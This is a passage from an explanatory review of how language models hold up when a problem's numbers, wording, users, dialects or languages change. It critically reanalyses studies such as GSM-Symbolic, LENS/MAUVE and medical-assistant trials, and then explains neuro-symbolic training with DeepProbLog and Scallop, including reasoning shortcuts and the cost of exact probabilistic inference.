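"Distilled" means developers trained a smaller model on R1's written reasoning. The 0.3% is suspicious because a distilled model with only 7 billion parameters scored 10.7%. A fault in the answer format may partly explain the low score. The newest OpenAI model in the study, o3-mini, came out in January 2025, long before GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so these figures don't indicate how those two would perform.

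### Arithmetic with new numbers

The best-known test of this kind dates from 2024. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned 100 questions from the school arithmetic test GSM8K into templates and filled each one with 50 sets of names and numbers. For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original questions was higher than the typical score on the new ones. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. In a separate test, the team added a clause that sounded relevant but wasn't (a problem about counting apples might mention that some are small), and accuracy fell by up to 65%. They hypothesized that the models were not capable of genuine logical reasoning and were imitating steps from their training data.

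Even then, GPT-4o lost almost no accuracy when the names and numbers changed. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) later re-evaluated 20 open-weight models in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* and found a statistically significant change in only eight. They also found that the new problems contained larger numbers than the originals, so part of the loss may come from harder arithmetic. Some of the eight models had trouble keeping track of which number belonged to what, while others made arithmetic errors or struggled to do two things at once.

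In *Adaptive Coopetition* (2025), DeepSeek-V3, Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o each scored about 90% on GSM-Symbolic and did similarly on the original questions. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2026) reports that three small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, still do worse on the new versions, but training helps. Llama 3.1 8B scored 52.9% without extra training, 70.7% after training on worked solutions and 79.6% after training focused on how the quantities in a problem relate to each other.

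Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, automated the process and avoided large numbers. A language model extracts a formula from each problem, and a program checks that the formula gives the known answer. The language model then proposes new numbers and edits to the text, and the program computes the new answer from the formula. In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, for a total of 72. The new version changes these to 30 friends and "a fifth as many", so the answer is 30 + 30/5 = 36.

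The team made new versions only of problems that OpenAI's GPT-OSS had solved, and discarded any that failed an automatic audit. That left 732 GSM8K problems out of 1,885. The other two sources, MAWPS and MultiArith, contain shorter and more regular problems.

| Model | GSM8K, original (%) | GSM8K, new numbers (%) | MAWPS, new numbers (%) | MultiArith, new numbers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 94.3 | 87.8 | 98.8 | 100.0 |
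| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 83.0 | 80.6 | 96.6 | 98.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 81.4 | 74.2 | 98.3 | 98.4 |

Barker and colleagues report drops on GSM8K of 12, 19 and 26 percentage points, all measured from 100%. That baseline is right only for GPT-OSS, which had solved every original question. Even its 12-point drop partly reflects luck. If it had a 94% chance of solving each question, asking it the same questions again unchanged would lower its score by about six points.

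The other two models had not solved all the original problems, so their true drops are smaller than reported. But the drops are probably larger than the table suggests, because the first column includes problems that were too hard for GPT-OSS. DeepSeek-R1's drop is between about 2 and 19 points, and Gemma 4's is between about 7 and 26. Some errors may have nothing to do with arithmetic. Gemma 4 scored lower on the original questions than the older Gemma 3 had in *Adaptive Coopetition*, and Barker and colleagues acknowledge that cut-off or unreadable outputs may have been counted as wrong answers.

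### Longer options and different nouns

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Generalization*, changed details that don't affect the answer. In one experiment, they had GPT-4o lengthen either the right option or one wrong option in multiple-choice questions without adding hints. For example, "Paris" might become "Paris, a city renowned for its art, fashion, and cuisine". In a manual check of 100 rewritten examples, one had changed the question's meaning.

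| Model | MMLU, original (%) | Right option longer (%) | One wrong option longer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.2 | 89.7 | 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85.4 | 94.1 | 75.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.5 | 85.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.3 | 89.0 | 36.3 |

All the models favoured the longer option, and the smallest did so by far the most. Its score fell 24 points compared with the original questions. The fall from 89 to 36 given in the paper's abstract is the gap between the two altered tests.

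In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to replace irrelevant nouns in GSM8K problems, such as the names of people and animals. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 86.7% to 79.5%, Qwen2.5 72B's from 92.3% to 81.9% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 54.7% to 51.7%. Stranger replacements lowered accuracy more, with Qwen2.5 7B falling from 83.5% to 70.7%. However, the instructions for these replacements also allowed changes to verbs, and a problem full of odd words may simply be harder to follow. Zhao and colleagues tested no reasoning models.

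### Leaked questions and shortcuts

There are two main explanations for these failures. One is test leakage: the published questions, or close copies of them, were in the training data, so the model partly remembers the answers and its score overstates what it can do with new questions. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) still reads the lower scores on GSM-Symbolic this way. The other is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a surface cue that happened to predict the answer in training, as the inference models of 2019 relied on word overlap. (The reasoning shortcuts of neural-symbolic systems are a related fault that arises when logical rules guide the training.)

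Leakage cannot explain the option-length results. If a model had memorized the right option, rewriting that option should have made it harder to recognize, but scores rose. A learned preference for long options would produce both the rise and the fall in scores. This preference may well come from human-written tests, where the correct option often needs more qualification than the wrong ones.

Leakage also cannot explain the early failures on the Alice problem, because the problem was new. A plausible shortcut is to copy the number next to "sisters", which gives M, the most common wrong answer on the versions that models failed. But a model that always copied this number would fail every version, so GPT-4 must sometimes have used a better method, and the numbers must have influenced which method it used.

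Leakage may still explain why a later model seemed to have overcome the problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, a month after the Alice problem became public. It solved nearly all the original versions, and a variant with Bob in place of Alice, but did badly when the problem included both Alice and Bob. To test whether training on the problem could cause this, Nezhurina and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples made from the original template. Its score rose from near zero to near 100% on most of the original versions, but it still did poorly on the problem with both names. Leakage could therefore have caused Claude's results, but the experiment doesn't show that it did, and a month is a short time for a new puzzle to reach a model's training data.

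The Llama experiment does not separate the two causes either, because the training examples could have taught the model a new shortcut of adding one to the number of sisters. In one version of the problem that names both siblings, Alice has 3 sisters, her brother Bob has 6 brothers, and the question is how many brothers Alice has. The answer is 7, but the shortcut gives 4.

A better experiment would control both causes. Researchers would train a model on data they know completely, then test it on questions that were or were not in that data, with a cue that points to the right or the wrong answer. The two causes predict different results:

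| Test question | Cue points to | If the model remembers answers | If the model follows the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the training data | Right answer | Correct | Correct |
| In the training data | Wrong answer | Correct | Wrong |
| New | Right answer | Wrong | Correct |
| New | Wrong answer | Wrong | Wrong |

A model with a sound method would be correct in all four rows. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) uses part of this design. It trains models on artificial tasks, such as moving the first letter of APPL to the end to get PPLA, and then tests them on strings of other lengths or in other formats. Because the researchers know all the training data, they can rule out leakage, which no outsider can do for a commercial model.

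### Do the failures show that models do not reason?

The argument that they do needs five premises:

1. A system that reasons about a problem has a method that works for every version with the same structure.
2. It is therefore equally accurate on all versions of equal difficulty.
3. The tests compare versions of equal difficulty.
4. Models are much more accurate on some of those versions than on others.
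5. Only a lack of reasoning explains the difference.

The evidence supports Premise 4 well for the Alice problem and the models of 2023 to early 2025. For arithmetic, the premise holds for some models but not others. Premise 3 is doubtful for GSM-Symbolic, which has larger numbers, and for the strangest noun replacements. It is fairly secure for the Alice problem because of the question about girls.

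The weakest step is from premise 1 to premise 2, because a person can know a method but misapply it. An accountant who gets one sum in twenty wrong can still reason. Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a novel goal, and that definition does not require success every time.

If the failures were occasional slips of this kind, premise 5 would be false as well. Occasional slips can cause frequent failures on long tasks. A system that gets 99% of steps right completes 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. Slips may explain part of the results in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), which made easy but tedious tasks longer until leading models failed. They may also explain some of GPT-OSS's errors with new numbers, since Barker and colleagues counted one answer per question.

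But random slips do not explain the Alice results. They would affect all four versions about equally, and taking the most common of many answers would remove most of them. On version 3, even GPT-4o's most common answer was 4 instead of 5, so voting would still have given the wrong answer. The errors were systematic, and the models often gave confident explanations for them.

A model can have a systematic fault and still reason. Nezhurina and colleagues explicitly declined to conclude that reasoning was entirely absent, because when the stronger models answered correctly, their written working was usually correct too. Stronger evidence against the general claim that models do not reason came in 2026, when models solved long-standing open mathematical problems. The solutions could not have been in the training data because nobody had found them. A chain of valid steps to a new result meets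 Mirzadeh and colleagues' own definition of reasoning, even if the models recombined familiar steps and tried many times, as human mathematicians also do.

It is therefore false to say in general that today's systems do not reason, and the tests never justified that conclusion. But the mathematical results do not show that the same systems are dependable on easy questions, because only one attempt at a proof has to succeed and a checker can reject the failures, whereas a customer usually sees the first answer.

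### What the tests establish

A correct answer to one version of a problem is weak evidence that a model will solve the next version, and an average score can hide a version that the model almost always fails. Scores on hard problems do not provide the missing evidence, as the friends problem showed. Many of the models tested were in daily use, but they were experimental in the sense that nobody had established an upper limit on how often they failed. The tests could not establish one because researchers chose the problems to expose faults rather than to represent what users ask.

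An airline assistant will get questions structured like the Alice problem. Suppose each passenger may check one bag, and a mother flying with her four children asks how many bags her family can check. The answer is five, but an assistant that forgot to count the mother, the same mistake as in the Alice problem, would answer four. The airline should test this question with many family sizes, several times each, and check the results for each size as well as the average. It should also keep some versions unpublished so that they cannot leak into the next model's training data.

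Using a calculator for the arithmetic would prevent errors in addition and multiplication but not this error, because the calculator would correctly multiply one bag by the four passengers the model had entered.

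## New users, places and months

Researchers made all the changes in the tests so far, but the questions a service receives also change in ordinary use. An airline opens a route to Lagos, people who have never used a chatbot try one, and customers ask different questions in August than in March. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) used their LENS method to measure such shifts in real chatbot conversations and the effect on models trained on other people's prompts.

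### The conversations

The data come from WildChat, a collection that Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed to share their chats. Between April 2023 and May 2024 they gathered 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses. Each record includes the time, the approximate location and a scrambled form of the IP address.

The service ran on Hugging Face, a site popular with AI developers, so its users were not typical customers. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared a later version of WildChat with records from Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that WildChat users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users. Travel accounted for 3.2% of conversations among light Copilot users but 0.6% among light WildChat users.

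### The 192 settings

Seegmiller and Preum kept the first message and first answer from 479,000 English conversations and divided them in three ways:

- By time, into twelve equal batches in date order, which they call months.
- By user group, according to how early a user first appeared and how many prompts the user sent per day. Each IP address counts as one user. Eight groups had enough data.
- By place, into nine cities and regions: California, Krasnodar Krai, Massachusetts, Michigan, Moscow, New York, Paris, Pennsylvania and Tokyo.

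A setting pairs training data from one source with test prompts from another, such as training on Tokyo and testing on California. There are 64 settings for time, 56 for user groups and 72 for places. The 27 training sets contain 5,000 or 10,000 examples each. The team fine-tuned (trained further) three open models, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, separately on each set, producing 81 models.

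In each setting, the tested model and a comparison model answer the same 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o picks the better answer or declares a tie. The comparison model starts from the same base but is trained on data from the new setting. When the Tokyo model is tested on California, for example, the comparison model is trained on other California prompts.

### How MAUVE compares two sets of prompts

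To measure how much the prompts themselves differ, Seegmiller and Preum relied mainly on a score that Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) introduced in *MAUVE* for comparing machine-written text with human text. It works in five steps:

1. A language model turns each text into an embedding, so that similar texts get similar numbers.
2. A clustering program sorts the texts from both sets together into clusters of similar ones.
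3. The share of each set that falls into each cluster gives two distributions, P and Q.
4. The program blends them into a mixture, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, and calculates how far each one is from R. For P, this distance is KL(P|R) = Σ P(j) log(P(j)/R(j)), summed over the clusters j.
5. It converts each distance into a number between 0 and 1, exp(−c × KL), plots the resulting pair for every λ between 0 and 1, and takes the area under the curve.

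A score of 1 means the two distributions are identical, and a score near 0 means they hardly overlap. The mixture is needed because comparing P and Q directly would give an infinite value if a cluster contained texts from only one set.

Suppose 80% of an airline's messages in March fall into a cluster about business travel and 20% into one about family holidays, and the shares are reversed in August. With λ = ½, the mixture is half business travel and half family holidays, and each month's distance from it is 0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4 = 0.19. Step 5 then gives a score of 0.82 if the constant c is 1 and 0.38 if c is 5. A MAUVE score of 0.54 is therefore meaningful only beside other scores calculated in the same way, and doesn't mean that 54% of the prompts match. For comparison, the team also scored random samples from the whole collection, which got 0.96.

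### What the 73% counts

| What changed | MAUVE | Tested model lost (%) | Won (%) | Tied (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44 | 37 | 16 |
| User group | 0.61 | 87 | 2 | 9 |
| Place | 0.05 | 88 | 1 | 9 |

These are averages over the three base models. The shares don't quite add up to 100%, perhaps because some of the judge's verdicts were unreadable. The paper's summary gives 88% for user groups, while its detailed results give 87.2%.

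The "73% average loss" in the abstract is the average of the three loss rates. It means the tested model lost 73% of its comparisons, not that its answers became 73% worse. If two assistants both state the baggage allowance correctly but one always adds a useful link, the other could lose every comparison without making a mistake.

The right baseline for a loss rate is the rate at which two equally good models would lose to each other, not zero. In one example, a Qwen2.5 7B model trained on months 0–3 answered prompts from month 7. It lost 53% of comparisons with a model trained on months 0–7, tied 15% and won about 30%. Two equally good models with that many ties would each have lost about 42%. Leaving out ties, the model trained on months 0–3 lost 64% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Across all the time settings, the loss rate without ties is only 54%.

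Part of this small disadvantage may come from the answers in the training data rather than the prompts. GPT-3.5 gave most of the answers in WildChat until the end of 2023, and GPT-4 did from January 2024. Models trained on later months therefore learned from better answers, which could help them win even if users' prompts had not changed.

### Why the other losses are so large

Better training answers cannot explain the results for user groups and places. Each training set there is the home data in some settings and the outside data in others, so a model that was better overall would also win when tested on other groups or places, but almost none did.

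The comparison models also had a bigger advantage here than in the time settings. The comparison model for Paris was trained only on Paris prompts, while the one for month 7 was trained on a sample from all eight months, about half of it from the same months as the other model's data. Because the comparisons differ in this way, the 44% and 88% do not show that a change of place does twice as much harm as a change of month.

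Repetition may have helped the comparison models as well. The team removed exact duplicates but split the data by message rather than by user, so one person's prompts could end up in both the training and test data. Heavy users often reused a template, so a comparison model may have been trained on the answer to a nearly identical prompt. This is a mild form of the test leakage described in the previous section. This leakage can't be the full explanation, because the loss rate hardly varied between groups even though light users' prompts were much less repetitive.

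A few prolific people may also have written much of the data for a "place". The paper gives two Pennsylvania prompts as examples of typical training data, and both ask for scripts about college sports. One of the Paris prompts is in French and evidently got past the English filter, so language may account for part of the low MAUVE score for places.

The team measured MAUVE between random samples but did not report how often models trained on two random samples beat each other. If each had won about 45% of the time, this simple control would have ruled out a fault in the procedure. Without it, the direction of the effect is believable, but the score of 88 to 2 between models with the same base needs replication.

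### Whether MAUVE predicts the losses

In the time settings, longer gaps between training and testing were associated with lower MAUVE scores and more losses. Tokyo and California were unusually similar for two places, with a MAUVE score of 0.54. The Tokyo model lost 77% of comparisons on Californian prompts, compared with 88% for the average pair of places.

However, the relationship does not hold across the three kinds of change. User groups were more alike than months were, yet their models lost about twice as often. An airline could review recent messages when its MAUVE score falls, but it could not conclude from any particular score that the assistant's answers were still good enough.

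It also helps to know whether new or existing users are causing a shift. Seegmiller and Preum found that later prompts in their sample tended to be longer and to specify the format of the answer. *Show or Tell?* (2026) also found that requests included more context over time. New users may explain these changes better than learning does. Hicke and Tomlinson followed about 12,000 Copilot users over six months of 2024 and found that individuals changed little, while most of the change came from new users with different habits. A new market or a link in the booking app is therefore probably a better reason for an airline to repeat its tests than another month having passed.

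### Dialects and large general models

LENS tests how well a fairly small model performs for one group after training on a few thousand examples from another. Its result applies most directly to an airline that fine-tunes such a model on its own chat logs. Increasing the model's size from 7 to 14 billion parameters did not help, but leading commercial models are trained on far broader data, so few users would differ as much from the people in that data. The test also covers only first messages in English, and its judge, GPT-4o, may give different ratings than passengers would.

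Large models still lose some accuracy when the user's dialect changes. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave models the same reasoning problems in standard American English and in African American English. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 88.0%, which raised its error rate by about a third, from 8.9% to 12.0%. The older Llama 8B fell from 55.9% to 50.2%.

Earlier models seem to have done worse. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) reports drops of 7 to 20 points on MMLU for Singaporean and African American English. These figures include only questions the models had answered correctly in standard English, which exaggerates the drop, as it did for GPT-OSS in Barker and colleagues' arithmetic tests.

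As with typos, the tokenizer is an obvious possible cause. Yang tested this by feeding nine small models the text one character at a time, which removes the difference in how words are split. The accuracy gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, so most of the gap probably comes from what the models learned.

Some dialects are much harder. In *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect* (2026), open models correctly defined, on average, 4% of words from the dialect of the German city of Mainz, compared with 87% of English words. A passenger's sentence would give a model more context than a single word, but the model may still misunderstand the one word that matters.

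*DialectLLM* (2026) found that even Claude Opus 4.1 had trouble identifying varieties of English, and argues that a model that can't identify them can't reliably understand the user. That doesn't follow, because people often understand an accent they can't place, and GPT-5.5 solved most of Yang's problems in dialect.

### Less-used languages and local facts

A wrong answer to a question in Yorùbá, a Nigerian language, can mean that the model misinterpreted the question or that it lacked the fact. In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) separated these causes with 100 questions about national statistics. They asked each question about Nigeria, the UK and the US, in English and four languages spoken in Nigeria. The table gives the average accuracy of eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.

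| Language of the question | About the US (%) | About the UK (%) | About Nigeria (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.2 | 49.2 | 20.1 |
| Yorùbá | 26.6 | 27.5 | 11.2 |

Afolabi and colleagues conclude that missing knowledge is the larger problem, because the gap between countries in English is about 30 points, while switching to Yorùbá lowers accuracy on Nigerian questions by only 9 points. But the models answered few Nigerian questions correctly even in English, and the switch lost them 44–47% of their correct answers whichever country the question was about. The strongest models lost a smaller share. On the Nigerian questions, Claude Opus 5 fell from 28% to 24% and GPT-5.6 from 28% to 22%, though with only 100 questions these drops could be due to chance.

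An airline can supply its baggage rules with each question, so missing knowledge is a smaller problem for it than misunderstood language. But it still has to find the right text to supply. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots with web search on BBC stories published that day. Accuracy was 79% in Hindi and 89–91% in the other five languages. The chatbots wrote fluent Hindi but often found the wrong source, and they cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. An airline assistant that searches policy pages could fail in the same way if the English pages are more complete or more recent than the Hindi ones.

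Training a model for a region does not reliably improve its performance there. Two 8-billion-parameter models adapted to African languages scored no more than 15% on the Nigerian questions in any language. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a test of riddles from many communities, regional versions of one small model did no better in their own regions than its other versions did. This seems to contradict the large home advantage in LENS. Perhaps a few thousand local examples teach a model few new facts but do teach it the style and format that local users ask for, which a judge rewards.

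Anthropic's *Multilingual support* lists its models' MMLU scores in other languages as percentages of their English scores, and advises customers to test every language they need. Nobody has established an upper limit on how often such models fail a particular group of users, and in that sense they are still experimental. An airline could start by testing each language and dialect separately, on messages from passengers whose messages it did not use for training. Each group's weight in the overall failure rate then depends on the operational profile, the mix of requests that the assistant will receive.

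### Medical questions from real people

Specialist subjects add another kind of shift, because test questions contain relevant details that real users often leave out. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ to work out what might be wrong, while a control group used their usual methods, mostly web search.

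When the models received the full description, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversations with participants, they mentioned one in only 66–73% of cases, and the participants included one in their own answers less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than the control group. In 16 of 30 conversations the team read closely, the participant's first message left out necessary information. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and a model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

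All three models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. The findings about test methods will probably stay relevant for longer. Scores on medical exam questions did not predict how well people did when using the models. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with LLMs playing patients, which got better and less varied results than the real people. An airline that tests its assistant on simulated passengers may therefore overestimate how well it will deal with real ones.

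## Training a neural network through logical rules

The models in the previous sections learned from examples, and their accuracy often changed when the names, numbers or users did. A logical rule stays the same across such changes. Addition works the same way for any two numbers, and a limit of one bag per passenger applies equally to families from Lagos and Paris. Some researchers therefore write such rules into the training process, so that the network learns only what no simple rule covers, such as what a handwritten 7 looks like or which phrases mean that a flight was cancelled.

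### Learning digits from their sums

The standard demonstration is the digit-addition task from the first section, which uses DeepProbLog, a logic programming language with neural networks built in. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues introduced the language in *DeepProbLog* (2018) and tested it further in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019). The network might see images of a 3 and a 5 labeled with their sum, 8, but the label doesn't reveal which digit is in which image.

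For each image, the network gives a probability to each of the ten digits. A one-line logical rule defines addition, and the program uses it to calculate how probable the correct sum is:

P(sum = s) = Σ p₁(a) × p₂(b), over all pairs with a + b = s

Here p₁(a) is the probability that the first image shows a, and p₂(b) the probability that the second shows b.

Suppose the label is 1, so the digits must be 0 and 1 or 1 and 0. The network gives the first image a probability of 0.8 of being a 0 and 0.1 of being a 1. For the second image, these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.6. Then

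P(sum = 1) = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.48 + 0.02 = 0.50

The loss is −ln P, which is 0.69 here and would be 0 if the network were certain of the correct sum. The error in the sum then trains the network as follows:

1. The pair "0, then 1" accounts for 0.48 of the 0.50, or 96%, and the reverse order for 4%.
2. Given the label, the first image is therefore a 0 with probability 0.96 and a 1 with probability 0.04. It cannot be anything else.
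3. The error signal is the difference between these probabilities and the network's own. For the first image it is +0.16 for 0, −0.06 for 1 and −0.10 for the other eight digits together.
4. Ordinary training adjusts the network's numbers to reduce these differences.

Only probabilities and error signals pass between the network and the logic program, so a developer can replace either without redesigning the other.

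Sums provide enough information to identify the ten digits. Let f(a) be the value the network gives to images of the digit a. A pair of images that both show a has the label 2a, so a network that gets every sum right must satisfy 2f(a) = 2a, and therefore f(a) = a.

Manhaeve and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with a similar network that had to learn the sums directly, without the rule:

| Training pairs | DeepProbLog, correct sums (%) | Network without the rule (%) |
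|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 97.2 | 93.5 |
| 3,000 | 92.2 | 78.3 |
| 300 | 67.2 | 23.6 |

The rule helps most when data are scarce, although with 300 pairs DeepProbLog's results varied widely from run to run. The rule also makes training more tolerant of bad labels. When 60% of the sums were replaced with random numbers, DeepProbLog still scored 92.9%, compared with 52.7% for the other network.

Without further training, the trained digit reader also added pairs of two-digit numbers with 93.4% accuracy. This task requires four correct readings instead of two, so the expected accuracy is about 0.972², or 94.5%. The addition rule evidently carried over to the new task, and the remaining errors came from misread digits, which the rule cannot correct.

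### Family relations in stories

CLUTRR is a language task with the same structure that uses short stories about families. In one story, Anna might have lunch with her father, Ben, who later phones his mother, Clara. The question is how Clara is related to Anna, and the answer, grandmother, appears nowhere in the story. There are 20 possible relations, and finding the answer may require chaining up to ten relations stated in the story.

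In *Scallop*, Li, Huang and Naik (2023) used their own programming language to train RoBERTa, a small language model, on 10,000 such stories. RoBERTa reads the relations stated in the text, and a logic program combines them using 92 handwritten facts such as "a father's mother is a grandmother". As with the digits, the training data give only the final answer.

Li and colleagues report a 25% improvement for Scallop over purely neural models, including a version of GPT-3 trained on CLUTRR. In a separate test, they trained the models on chains of two or three relations and tested them on chains of up to ten. Scallop's accuracy fell as the chains grew longer, but more slowly than the neural models' accuracy did.

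Most of the errors came from reading the text, where RoBERTa extracted only 84.7% of the relations correctly. If the errors were independent and any one made the answer wrong, the system would get 61% of three-step chains right but only 19% of ten-step chains.

The rules are imperfect too. *Less but Sufficient* (2026) reports that kinship rules correctly answer 2,306 of 2,307 CLUTRR questions, but only after excluding questions whose answers are ambiguous in real families, such as some about step-relatives and in-laws. Rules that connect siblings through a shared parent can also fail for half-siblings. An airline's rules would have similar exceptions, and if the rules left one out, an assistant that applied them consistently would make the same mistake every time it came up.

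Extracting relations from text is still the weak point in newer work. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) adds a trained logic module to a language model with 7 billion parameters. When given the family relations directly, the module answered correctly on every story of five to ten relations. When it relied on the model's initial reading of the text, its accuracy fell to 34.6%. The model identified 88.6% of the stated relations but also produced false relations for 31% of the pairs that the story did not connect. Training the part that reads the text raised accuracy to 64.6%, about twice what the model achieved by reasoning in words, but still below the accuracy of the leading reasoning models and of GPT-4o combined with handwritten rules.

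### Right answers from wrong symbols

In digit addition, the labels leave only one correct way to read the images. In the version without sums as labels, the first two digits only have to add up to the third, so more than one reading can satisfy the rule.

If the network reads all images of the same digit the same way, the rule permits exactly two solutions. The example 0 + 0 = 0 requires f(0) = 0, where f(a) is the network's reading of digit a. The examples 1 + 1 = 2, 2 + 1 = 3 and so on require f(a) = a × f(1). Since f(9) cannot exceed 9, f(1) must be 0 or 1. One solution reads every digit correctly and the other reads every digit as 0, and both have zero loss. Manhaeve and colleagues found that the network quickly learned to read every digit as 0 unless they added something to prevent it.

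*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and Teso, 2023) defines such reasoning shortcuts as unintended optima of the training objective. A network that learns one scores as well in training as it could with the intended meanings.

Marra and colleagues discuss a driving example from that work in which a car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. The training data record only whether the car should stop, so the network can represent pedestrians as red lights and still make every decision correctly. The fault becomes dangerous when someone reuses the network in an emergency vehicle, which may cross red lights but must still stop for pedestrians.

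The same could happen in an airline assistant. Suppose passengers get a refund if the airline cancels the flight or moves it to another day, and the network learns only from past refund decisions. It could label both events "cancelled" and still get every refund decision right. If the airline later used the "cancelled" symbol to decide who gets extra compensation for cancellations, it would also pay passengers whose flights were only moved.

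Ordinary tests do not expose such a fault, because the final answers are correct. Developers have to inspect the symbols themselves or use them in a new rule. In *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) inspected Scallop's symbols on CLUTRR. In one story, Scallop wrongly inferred that Benjamin was Timothy's son, and this error led it to the correct answer. An LLM identified the true relations in the same story, but the logic program could not derive an answer from them. The team then checked every question that Scallop got right and the LLM with the program got wrong, and found that Scallop had misread the relations in all of them.

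### Remedies for reasoning shortcuts

| Remedy | How it helps | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Label some of the symbols directly | Ties a symbol to its intended meaning | People have to define and label the symbols, which this kind of training was meant to avoid |
| Penalise a network that uses too few symbols | Prevents solutions such as all zeros | Someone has to tune the penalty, and two symbols can still swap meanings |
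| Require that the input can be rebuilt from the symbols | Stops the network from discarding information | Swapped symbols preserve all the information |
| Add more rules or tasks | Rules out some wrong meanings | Others may remain, and a mistaken rule does harm |
| Take the symbols from a pretrained model | Needs no manual labels | The system inherits that model's misunderstandings |
| Let users correct symbols | Fixes errors where they arise | It takes people's time, and they must be able to understand the symbols |

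Direct labels have the clearest experimental support. Manhaeve and colleagues trained two networks on images of two coins, labelled only "same" or "different". Swapping heads and tails for both coins leaves every answer unchanged, so the networks cannot learn from these labels which side is which. In 100 runs without further labels, the networks learned the intended meanings 11% of the time, learned an equivalent but unintended solution 33% of the time, and found no solution in the rest. When ten of the 100 training images also had a label for the side one of the coins showed, the networks learned the intended meanings in 92% of runs.

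The penalty for using too few symbols worked reliably on the three-digit task only when it was strong enough. At a strength of 2, the network still classified every digit as 0. At 4 it sometimes learned the digits, and at 8 it always did. The penalty suits handwritten digits because all ten occur about equally often. It would suit airline messages less well, because most of them might really be about baggage.

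*Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato and Teso, 2023) discusses the limits of both reconstruction and direct labels, and *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) includes an impossibility result on bounding the risk of shortcuts. A developer should therefore use labelled examples to check that the important symbols have their intended meanings, rather than rely on the rules to ensure this.

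### The cost of exact probabilities

For two digits, the formula for a sum adds at most ten products. N digits have 10^N possible assignments, or 10,000 for four digits and 10 billion for ten. The general task, called weighted model counting, is to find every assignment of values that satisfies the rules, multiply the probabilities within each one, and add up the products.

Exact weighted model counting is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Every known method takes exponential time in the worst case, and training may repeat the calculation for every example.

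DeepProbLog calculates these probabilities exactly. Li and colleagues found that it took about six hours to make one pass through the training data for sums of two digits, while Scallop took between 34 seconds and about three minutes. For sums of four digits, DeepProbLog took 40 days to process 4,000 examples, or about 14 minutes each.

But a program can add digits without listing every combination by keeping a running total. It stores one probability for each possible total so far and updates these probabilities with each new digit. This takes 570 multiplications for four digits and 4,140 for ten, whereas listing every combination of ten digits would produce 10 billion. *DeepProofLog* (2025) does something similar for long numbers by adding one column at a time and carrying, so each column involves only 100 pairs of digits.

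The amount of computation depends on whether the rules can be broken into small steps like this. A program can also convert the rules into a reusable arithmetic circuit, a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications. Manhaeve and colleagues needed only 19 circuits for all their single-digit sums, one for each possible total. For some rules, the circuit can grow exponentially.

Logic can also slow down a finished system. *REASON* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured six neural-symbolic systems in use, including the geometry program AlphaGeometry, and found that logical and probabilistic steps took between 35% and 64% of the running time. Graphics processors handle these steps poorly because the steps access scattered locations in memory instead of performing the same operation on large blocks of numbers. A chip designed for such work was 12 to 50 times faster in the team's tests, but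 most companies would have to use ordinary hardware.

### What approximate methods give up

Scallop saves time by keeping only the k most probable ways of reaching an answer. In the worked example with the label 1, k = 1 would keep the 0.48 and drop the 0.02, so the total would be only slightly too low. The error is larger early in training, when the network cannot yet tell digits apart. Each of the ten pairs that add up to 9 then has a probability of about 0.01. With k = 3, the program calculates a total of 0.03 instead of 0.10 and trains the network towards three pairs chosen almost at random.

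A larger k reduces this problem, but computation time rises quickly. On sums of four digits, raising k from 3 to 10 increased the time for one pass from 77 seconds to 4,329. Li and colleagues recommend 3 as a good compromise.

Marra and colleagues describe several alternatives:

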